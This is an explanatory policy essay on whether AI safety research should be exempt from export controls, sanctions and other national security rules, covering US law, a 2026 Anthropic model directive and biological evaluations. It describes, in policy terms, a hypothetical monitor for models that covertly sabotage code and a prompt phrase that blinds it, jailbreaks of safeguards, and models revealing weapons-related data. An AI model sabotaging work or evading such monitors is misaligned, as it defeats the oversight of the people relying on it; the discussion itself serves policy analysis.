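# Should AI safety research be exempt from national security restrictions?

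## What would it mean to exempt AI safety research?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns the most advanced models, which governments increasingly treat as strategic technology. The United States and China both limit which AI goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. These limits usually depend on what a technology can do and where it is going, and a researcher's wish to make AI safer makes little difference. An exemption would change this by stating in writing that a restriction does not apply to safety research.

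Supporters of an exemption point out that an accident with a powerful AI system in one country can hurt people in all the others, so each country has reason to want its rivals' systems to be safe. Opponents answer that a country's safety findings can also help a rival improve its AI or find weaknesses in that country's systems.

This became a practical matter in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and later lifted them. In October China drafted export controls covering 23 AI technologies, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Between those two events the governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade talks, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected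 to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Methods for testing models are safety research, so the two governments are tightening control of AI knowledge while planning to share some of it.

### What counts as safety research

The field has no official boundary, but most of the work falls into five kinds.

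- Alignment training shapes a model so that it pursues what its developers or users intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the sort of answer they preferred.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict what it does. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model states something false, and build a lie detector on it.
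- Robustness work makes a model behave well on unusual or hostile inputs, and safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stand between a model and people who would misuse it. A lot of this consists of attacking one's own product. Before the launch of its model Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They were looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
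- An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. One design gives some people a model's help with a dangerous task, gives others no help, and compares how far each group gets.
- Verification checks a claim about an AI system or its hardware. Given a model and a dataset, say, an inspector might confirm or refute the developer's statement that the model learned from that dataset.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Evaluation uncovers new information about a system, whereas verification mostly tests a statement that somebody has already made. The difference matters to a government with secrets, which might let a foreign inspector confirm how much computing power a training run used but refuse to let the inspector find out what the resulting model can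 do.

All five kinds share a purpose but carry different risks. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example of safety work that also makes models perform better, an effect often called capability spillover in this debate. They also point to evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, where the test itself can contain information that a government would never give a rival. An exemption that defines safety research purely by its aim will therefore cover some work with commercial or military value.

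Besides research, AI safety involves shared procedures, such as company safety frameworks, common definitions of an "AI incident", and rules for who reports what to whom. Bucknall and colleagues count these among the technical areas where rivals could cooperate. Most of these procedures record what everyone involved already knows, so exempting them matters less than exempting new findings.

### How a state can restrict research

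*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) surveys the tools that US law gives the government over AI. Its guesses about which tools the government would use are out of date, but its descriptions of them are still useful. The main tools that apply to research are these.

- Export controls require a license before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The rules that matter most for AI are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses; the State Department runs a stricter set, ITAR, for military items. Chips have been the main AI target so far. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added license requirements for advanced chips bound for overseas data centers that supply large amounts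 of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.
- Deemed-export rules reach people who never cross a border. When someone releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's home country, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains.
- Classification makes information an official secret. Its most sweeping form is the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information relevant to making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists. Secrecy orders are much narrower: under a 1951 law, the US patent office can block disclosure of an invention in a patent application if publication would be "detrimental to national security".
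- Review before publication means that researchers submit drafts to a government body, which can recommend cuts or advise against publishing. The United States has tried versions of this in cryptography and biotechnology.
- Conditions on funding let an agency set terms for anyone who takes its money. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit their partnerships with foreign institutions, most of them Chinese, and to end the problematic ones within two weeks or risk losing funds, as Hollingsworth reported in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026).
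- Visa limits keep foreign students and researchers out of sensitive fields. They can stop some espionage, but Fischer and colleagues warn that they also cost American companies and universities talent.
- Sanctions on institutions single out particular universities, companies or laboratories. The Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, names foreign organizations that exporters may supply only with a license.

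Normally an agency proposes a new rule and takes public comments. But according to Lawfare, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, can also impose a license requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter.

The effect of an exemption depends on which restrictions it covers. Export controls, classification and prepublication review depend largely on what a document contains, so an exemption based on topic can work for them. But a visa officer looks at a person, and a funding agency may look at a list of partner institutions, such as the Pentagon's, which has 130 names according to Hollingsworth. Even if the Commerce Department exempted every alignment paper from the Export Administration Regulations, a paper's author could still fail to get a visa, and a university could still lose a grant over the author's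 employer. Commerce can rewrite its own export rules, but it can't set the Pentagon's funding terms or decide who enters the country, so a broad exemption would take several agencies, or Congress.

### Publishing, transferring and collaborating

People who argue about "sharing safety research with China" often have different acts in mind.

Publishing a finding irreversibly gives it to everyone, including a rival's developers, allies, companies at home, critics who may find a mistake in it, and criminals.

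Transferring means privately giving unpublished findings to a particular recipient. The sender chooses who receives them and what to include. A government can do this deliberately, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. A transfer can also be an email between two researchers or, under the deemed-export rule, a conversation between colleagues in the same American office.

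Collaborating means doing the research together, so both sides learn things that never appear in a paper, such as which approaches failed and how the other side's laboratory works. It may also require access to each other's systems. Bucknall and colleagues list the danger that a partner could plant a hidden backdoor in software or hardware that the two sides build together. This danger hardly arises when somebody reads a published article.

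Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish collaboration from coordination, in which governments agree on a goal and then pursue it independently. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024. Governments can sign such a statement without sharing research findings, so it needs no exemption.

Arguments about one act often fail when applied to another. "It all gets published anyway" is a fair point about published papers, but it doesn't apply to a result that a company has kept to itself. Fear of backdoors is a reason for care in joint projects, but a poor reason to stop anyone from posting a paper. United States export controls already treat publishing differently, because they exclude research results meant for open publication under a rule known as the fundamental research exclusion. An exemption would therefore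 change less for publishing than for sharing unpublished results or working on joint projects.

### Four possible answers

A government could exempt all AI safety research, exempt only listed areas, consider exemptions case by case, or give safety research no special treatment. It could also combine these approaches, for example by exempting publication but reviewing joint projects individually.

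A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A researcher at an American AI company has built a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model covertly sabotages the code it is writing. The draft paper includes the method, figures on how often it works, and a short phrase that stops the monitor from working when someone puts it in the prompt. The company has no plan to publish. A scientist at a Chinese university who works on the same problem asks to see the draft.

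Under a full exemption, the researcher can send all of it, including the phrase, without asking any official. The employer could still refuse, since an exemption lifts the state's restrictions but not trade secret protection. The advantages are speed and certainty, since a warning about a dangerous flaw could reach the people who need it the same day. But much would depend on how "safety" is defined, because a company that wanted to sell a performance trick abroad would have a strong incentive to describe it as alignment work. And in the invented case, anyone who receives the defense also receives the attack.

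Under an exemption for listed areas, the government would specify in advance which kinds of work are unrestricted. If the list included monitoring methods but not working attacks, the researcher could send the method and probably the figures, but would have to cut the phrase or check whether it needs a license. Bucknall and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They find that the risk of cooperation depends heavily on the area, and that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on joint infrastructure or evaluations. However, they were judging areas for cooperation and did not propose a legal exemption. A list can also go out of date. If nobody had thought of monitors like this one when officials drafted it, the researcher's work would not be exempt until someone updated the text.

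Under case-by-case review, no topic is exempt or restricted in advance. The researcher submits the draft and names the recipient, and an official approves it, refuses it, or approves part of it with conditions. The Commerce Department did something like this for access to a model in June 2026, when it let "certain trusted partners" use Anthropic's Mythos 5 while keeping its general license requirement in place, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The official can weigh the blinding phrase against the value of the monitor, which is impossible with a fixed list. But the researcher has to wait, and the official needs enough expertise to understand the draft. Fischer and colleagues thought government screening of AI papers before publication would be hard to run outside a few very specific subfields because the research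 community is so large.

Without an exemption, the monitor would fall under the same rules as a paper on making models faster, which would not ban sharing it outright. If the company decided to publish after all, the fundamental research exclusion would generally allow it. As long as the result stays private, someone has to check whether the information is on a control list, whether the Chinese university is on a sanctions list, and whether any funder objects. If none of these checks finds a problem, the researcher can send the draft. Officials don't have to decide what counts as safety research, and nobody gains by relabeling their work. The drawback is that some researchers will never send drafts the law would have allowed, because they can't tell whether the rules apply or because their employer would rather refuse than pay a lawyer to find out.

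## What does US law already let safety researchers share?

US law already lets safety researchers share most of what they produce. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), published findings generally need no license, regardless of who reads them. Most unpublished work on alignment or interpretability does not need one either, because it is not on any control list. Sharing can still be restricted for certain recipients or uses, or when the work contains something dangerous in itself, such as instructions for growing a pathogen.

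### The export-control test, in order

Somebody who wants to know whether a document needs a license under the EAR has four things to settle.

The first question is whether the document contains "technology" or software. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that it makes no difference whether a person or an AI model wrote it. An essay on why deceptive models would be dangerous probably isn't technology, since nobody could build anything from it. Working code for a monitor is software. A recipe for training a model to refuse harmful requests could well be technology, so a careful lawyer would continue with the test.

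Two exclusions cover information that is public or intended to become public. The first, *§ 734.7 Published* in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), removes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is unlimited distribution at a conference "generally accessible to the interested public". Before publication, a researcher may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, to people doing fundamental research, or to the organizers of an open conference, provided the researcher intends it to become public if accepted.

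The Commerce Department has made two exceptions to this exclusion. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, and so do files ready to run on a machine that makes a firearm. Neither exception affects much alignment research, though some verification tools use cryptography. But they show that the government can keep restricting a dangerous kind of information after someone has posted it, and it could try the same with some kinds of AI information.

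The other exclusion puts results outside the EAR if they come from fundamental research and are "intended to be published", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish and share widely, as long as they have accepted no proprietary or national security limits on doing so. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the exclusion still applies if every journal rejects the paper.

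This wording doesn't limit the exclusion to universities, so a company's safety team can use it too. But the exclusion stops applying to a result when the company decides to keep that result to itself. An AI company that publishes most of its interpretability work can therefore still be subject to the EAR for the results it holds as trade secrets.

The rules are less clear about review before publication. The regulation allows a sponsor to check a draft for its own confidential information and to delay publication briefly to protect patent rights. AI companies may also hold a draft back to see whether it would help attackers, and the regulation has no provision for that. On a literal reading, a draft that such a review could still block is not "intended to be published" until the company clears it. Until then, the draft would be subject to the EAR, but this usually changes little because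 of the next step.

That step is the Commerce Control List, which lists goods, software and technology that need a license for particular reasons and countries. It has no entry for alignment methods, interpretability tools or jailbreak defenses. Lawyers call an unlisted item EAR99, and an EAR99 item can normally go to China without a license. So the unpublished monitor in the earlier example, including the blinding phrase, could probably have gone to the Chinese scientist if the scientist's university was not on a restricted list.

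Finally, the restrictions also depend on who receives the information and where. According to Just Security, if information is on a control list, sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no license, giving it to a South African inside the United States may need one, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal altogether.

### When unlisted research needs a license

Published information is not subject to the EAR at all. Unpublished information that is on no control list has weaker protection, because it is still subject to the EAR and four things can make it require a license.

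Sharing can require a license if the recipient is on the Entity List. For most organizations on the list, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. A safety researcher needs a license to email unreleased code to a laboratory under this requirement, even if the code is harmless. Scientists at that laboratory can still download published papers like anyone else.

The list's restrictions may soon cover more companies. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended them to any company that listed organizations own by at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The government suspended this "Affiliates Rule" after six weeks, and the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. If the suspension lapses then, researchers will have to find out who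 owns a Chinese partner before sending it anything unpublished.

The EAR also requires a license for unlisted items if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that they will go into a prohibited end use: nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or certain military and intelligence work. A method for making image recognition robust is unlisted, but a researcher who knows that a missile designer wants it for guidance needs a license.

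A safety document can also fall under the control list because of its subject matter. The list names many pathogens and toxins, and exporting to China the technology for producing them requires a license. The list also covers hacking tools, but it excludes technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The risk is therefore mainly in evaluations, because a report on what a model can do may contain the dangerous information itself.

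Finally, an individual order to one company can do it, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

Many institutions are stricter than the regulations. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for its research administrators, states that the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover research conducted outside the United States or collaborations with listed parties. Section 734.8 of the EAR has no such geographical limit. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an older set of official answers, also said that it made no difference where researchers worked or where the research was done. The university has reasons for caution, since it must obey several sets of rules at once, and a joint project usually involves unpublished information and equipment as well as papers. Funders can add further limits. The US National Science Foundation, for example,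 has a notice headed *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*.

These rules make publishing legally easier than private sharing. A researcher can post a new jailbreak publicly, where criminals can also read it, without asking the Commerce Department. Sending it confidentially to an affected developer could require a license if that developer is on the Entity List. The difference hardly matters for most safety findings, because publishing them does no harm. But when a finding is dangerous until someone fixes the flaw, private sharing is safer, and the law makes it harder than publishing.

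### The stricter military rules

ITAR, the State Department's export rules for military items, controls "technical data" about the weapons and other defense articles on its list. It might cover a study of how to stop a targeting system from misidentifying objects, but not an alignment paper about a chatbot, which has nothing to do with any item on the list.

ITAR also excludes public information, but more narrowly. Information enters its "public domain" through particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and fundamental research at universities. Just Security warns that posting information on a public website can make it "published" under the EAR without meeting the ITAR standard. Both regimes define fundamental research similarly. ITAR covers work whose results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the scientific community", in the wording quoted by Oklahoma State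 University, and university research loses this status if the researchers accept restrictions on publication. The larger difference is for companies, because ITAR limits the fundamental research exclusion to universities. An industrial safety team working on a military system therefore can't qualify just because it usually publishes its research. It must show that the information reached the public through another approved channel, or get a license, which the State Department has a general policy of refusing for China.

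### Four cases at one laboratory

Under the deemed-export rule, sharing technology or source code with a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export, even if the colleague only sees it on a screen. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or people with asylum in the United States. For everyone else, the Commerce Department goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats a Chinese citizen who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

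Suppose that a Chinese citizen on a work visa has joined the safety team of an American AI company.

Once the team posts an interpretability paper and its code on a public website, the new colleague can read them, discuss them and send them to anyone in China. None of this is an export under the EAR. The same applies while the team is drafting, if it intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, warns its staff that limits on the citizenship of team members also count as restrictions. A company that kept the Chinese researcher off the project as a precaution could weaken its claim that the work is excluded from the EAR.

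The team has also written a tool that detects sabotage in AI-written code. Because the company has decided not to release it, the tool is proprietary and subject to the EAR. It isn't on any control list, so the Chinese researcher can still work on the source code in the office without a license. But the company would need a license for the researcher to email the code to a former supervisor at a university on the Entity List.

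An internal evaluation report is harder to classify. Testers might ask a model for help producing a listed pathogen, and the report might reproduce its best answers with the testers' corrections. If the answers only repeat published papers, they are outside the EAR. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and the corrections are also new. Sharing that part of the report with the Chinese researcher could be an unlicensed export to China, even though the report's only purpose is to make the model safer. The company can move the biology into a restricted annex and let the whole team read the rest, including the scores.

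The tester may cause the same problem just by using the model, even without a report. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that ITAR would probably control in at least one category of weapons. Internal versions may lack the safeguards of the public ones, and safety staff are employed to test their limits. The usual remedy is a technology control plan, under which the employer logs what staff do with the models, screens who may use them and audits the arrangement. Defense companies and universities have worked this way for years, so the law doesn't force an AI company to exclude foreign safety researchers, though it adds work and some risk.

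In the last case, the researcher speaks at an invitation-only workshop in Singapore. A closed meeting isn't "generally accessible to the interested public", so the talk doesn't count as publication. That doesn't matter if the slides contain only published work or results that the team means to publish. If they contain proprietary results, the talk is an export to everyone in the room. Most alignment results would still need no license, but the company should check the participant list beforehand, because someone on it may work for an organization on the Entity List. It should also remove anything in the slides that comes from the biology report.

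### Model weights

Much interpretability research is impossible without a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behavior. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That was roughly double the figure for the most advanced models of the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The official preamble, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justified the controls on the grounds that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

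The entry excluded models whose weights were published, as defined in section 734.7, and the rule's security guidelines for data centers also exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Closed weights could go to approved organizations from a list of favored countries, but not to China. An American company would therefore have needed a license to give its largest model privately to a Chinese safety institute, but the institute could still have studied any model whose weights a developer had published.

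No one ever had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Its main requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations until the Bureau formally removed it in the chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

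Closed weights are now in much the same position as the unreleased safety tool. They have no control-list entry of their own, but they are still subject to the EAR while a company keeps them private. The company may need a license to share them if the recipient is on the Entity List, the end use is prohibited or an individual order requires one.

Different rules apply when foreigners can use a model but don't receive its weights. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau has long held that a company doesn't export software by hosting it on an American server for foreign users, as long as they can't download it and receive no code or controlled technology. On that view, a Chinese evaluator could test an American model over the internet without a license, provided its answers contained nothing controlled.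 The June 2026 directive is hard to reconcile with that view because it required a license before any foreign person, in any country, could have Anthropic's two models, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The November rule also narrows the Bureau's older position, though it concerns computing power from advanced chips. Outside evaluators can therefore no longer be sure that remote access is allowed without a license.

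### The 1985 directive and the First Amendment

The exclusion for fundamental research reflects a Cold War policy choice. In 1985, after a dispute over whether Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covers federally funded fundamental research in science, technology and engineering. Where national security requires control of the results, the government is supposed to classify them. Otherwise, "[n]o restriction may be placed on the conduct or reporting" of the research, except as statutes provide (quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to contracts between universities and companies).

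University safety researchers with federal grants can point to this directive when an agency proposes vague limits on unclassified work. But a president can replace the directive, Congress can override it, and it doesn't cover research that AI companies fund themselves, which includes much of the work on the most advanced models.

The Constitution is a firmer limit, and the relevant cases are mostly about encryption. In the 1990s the government required licenses for exporting strong encryption software. When Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting a cryptography textbook and a disk with source code from the book, it required a license only for the disk. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington, D.C., rejected Karn's First Amendment challenge.

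Other judges disagreed. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The majority objected especially to the discretion officials had over what to allow. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government can still restrict protected speech, however. Because it had meanwhile relaxed the license requirement, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the requirement was valid, and the Supreme Court never took up the question.

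A license requirement for publishing alignment papers would raise serious constitutional problems, and one for publishing safety code would probably face a strong challenge. Private transfers have less protection. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit accepted controls on giving foreign companies technical data closely related to weapons. A court could apply the same reasoning to an unpublished attack on a military AI system.

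US courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. Publishing weights is a way to share research, and people can study and modify them much as they do code. But nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, and most users care mainly about what the weights make a computer do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court has generally required that the censor decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court promptly review the decision. A licensing system that met these requirements could survive whether or not judges eventually decide that weights are speech, and researchers who want to release weights would at least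 know how long they had to wait.

### Sanctions and scientific conferences

Sanctions are a separate body of law, administered by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Its strictest list, of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), bars Americans from nearly all dealings with those on it, including services. Export controls limit what Americans may send to an organization, but SDN sanctions can also affect what Americans do with something the organization sends them, such as a paper.

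This became a public dispute in March 2026, when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference and a major outlet for safety research, announced new limits on who could submit papers. Its foundation is in California and must follow US law. Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference would refuse papers from researchers at any institution under US sanctions, after previously refusing only those from a narrower list. The sanctions database NeurIPS used includes dozens of Chinese organizations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

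Within days, senior Chinese researchers resigned from roles at the conference and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On March 27, four days after the dispute began, NeurIPS apologized and withdrew the wider ban. It said it had issued the ban in error and had meant to exclude only organizations on the list that it described as aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers. The dispute continued, and in April The Wire China reported that Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding for the conference and that some Chinese scientists were refusing to help run its peer review.

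NeurIPS has kept the narrower ban and refuses papers from anyone it reasonably believes to be affiliated with an SDN. Its *Institutional Eligibility* page says peer review, editing and publishing are "services" that US law strictly forbids it to give an SDN. This policy may be more cautious than the law requires. Since 1988 a statute has exempted "informational materials" from most sanctions of this kind, and in 2004 OFAC told IEEE, the engineering society, that it could review and edit papers by authors in Iran. But OFAC has read the exemption narrowly where Americans help to create new work, and its answer to IEEE didn't settle what a conference may do for an organization that is itself an SDN.

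The Entity List creates no comparable problem. A laboratory on it can submit a safety paper to an American conference, and reviewers can send back comments meant to help get the paper published. NeurIPS went further than the law required because it confused one list with another. Exempting safety research from export controls would not have prevented that mistake.

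## When have security rules got in the way of safety work?

US law leaves most safety research unrestricted, so security rules have got in the way in only a few areas. The clearest losses came in 2026, when Anthropic's own foreign employees could not legally use the company's two newest models for at least two weeks, and a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, came out without pre-release tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Lawyers have described the problem in most detail for biological testing, but the harm there is still mostly feared. The known effects in these cases fell largely on colleagues and allies, so they are better evidence about sharing with Britain or Canada than about sharing with China.

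### A biological evaluation, from prompt to report

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models often outperformed human experts in biology. AI companies therefore test whether a new model would help somebody make a weapon, and many of the best testers are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain how a company can break export law by using foreign testers, even if the whole test takes place in the United States.

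Suppose an American company wants to know whether its model could help someone produce ricin, a plant toxin, or turn anthrax into a weapon. Unpublished information on producing ricin falls under the EAR, and information on weaponizing anthrax can fall under the stricter ITAR. Because of the deemed-export rule, the company may need a license at five points, even to share such information with foreign colleagues in the same office.

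1. Writing the prompts. A good test question often contains expert knowledge. A Canadian who helps to write the ricin questions may receive controlled information from American colleagues.
2. Sharing the test protocol. A contractor's instructions for the anthrax test may describe ways to weaponize spores, and the contractor may send them to a British employee of the AI company.
3. Running the test. The model's answers appear on the tester's screen. If they include production details that nobody has published, a foreign tester has just received them.
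4. Reporting. The report documents dangerous answers and how easily testers got around the safeguards. A European academic at an American university might then analyze it.
5. Fixing the model. Engineers who build a filter need to know what it should block, so some of the same material changes hands again.

How much this matters depends on nationality and on which rules apply. The EAR allows certain biological technologies to be shared without a license with members of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western participants that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. The Canadian can therefore probably work on the ricin questions without a license, but a Brazilian might need one. The EAR also has an exception for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefense, which might cover some of AISI's work. ITAR is much stricter. Its exemptions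 for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents, so the British employee can't see the anthrax protocol until the State Department agrees.

A first license can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company in a hurry might use only American testers, or test less. But both departments can grant authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A company that plans ahead could do most of the waiting before it has a model to test. It would still have to wait whenever it brought in a new specialist or tested something outside the authorization.

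Americans on the team have a different worry, because the EAR forbids them, wherever they are, to provide a service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A tester who gets a model to explain how to modify a pathogen has literally obtained some help with a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest testing should not count as assistance, but as of December 2025 the Commerce Department had not said so, and violations can lead to prison.

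OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a submission to the White House on October 27, 2025. It asked for general authorizations so that companies could test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licenses. Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking both departments for basic guidance. The White House's June 2026 testing arrangements concern the government's own access to models, which is a different problem.

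So there is good evidence that the rules cause friction, since a leading developer complained about it and a first license can take longer than the test. There is less evidence of harm. Bloomfield and colleagues don't name any evaluation that a company dropped, or any dangerous ability that testers missed because a foreign expert was absent. This doesn't prove much, since a company would be unlikely to publicize either. Their main example of what foreign experts contribute is a paper in *Science*, in which researchers at American, Swiss and British institutions exposed and helped to fix weaknesses that AI had opened in the screening of DNA orders. The paper shows why foreign experts are worth having, but also that an international team could do this work under the existing rules.

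### What testers may do with the answers

The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, got information that was probably ITAR-controlled from four American developers' models without using jailbreaks. An expert who used to classify items for the State Department helped assess the answers. But the institute's staff did not build anything to test whether the answers were correct, and in Just Security they call the result a proof of concept. It shows that models can produce such material, but not how often they do or how much of it would work.

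Anyone who records such answers during a test may therefore hold controlled technical data. Checking whether an answer is controlled can take an expert hours, which is impractical for an evaluation with thousands of answers. The easiest safe policy is to keep all transcripts on sensitive subjects from foreign colleagues, even though many of the transcripts are harmless. Secrecy also makes results harder to check. The institute has not disclosed which weapons categories it tested, to avoid showing people a way around ITAR, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

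An American tester who emails a public model's controlled answer to somebody in London may need a license, even though that person might get the same answer by asking the model directly. On the institute's reading, though, a developer that runs a model and decides who can use it is probably the exporter of what the model produces, including its answers to users abroad. Civil liability for export violations doesn't require intent, so a user's jailbreak wouldn't by itself excuse the developer.

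Bloomfield and colleagues consider this liability useful because a company that may be liable for its model's exports has a reason to find out before release what the model will reveal. They want the government to make testing easier without removing that incentive. An exemption for test transcripts would be compatible with this aim, but one that also covered whatever a released model revealed to the public would not.

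### The directive of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the government went much further and restricted two entire models, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that users could jailbreak the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

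The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it could provide either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

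Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown thinks this fear had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities. But the regulation Lutnick cited is tied to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against all foreigners. Because the order was that broad, it covered allied testers and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

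Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. On the day of the order, it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Axios, Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

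Administration officials and a source close to Anthropic disagree about whether the company refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details on the first call and wanted Fable offline within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

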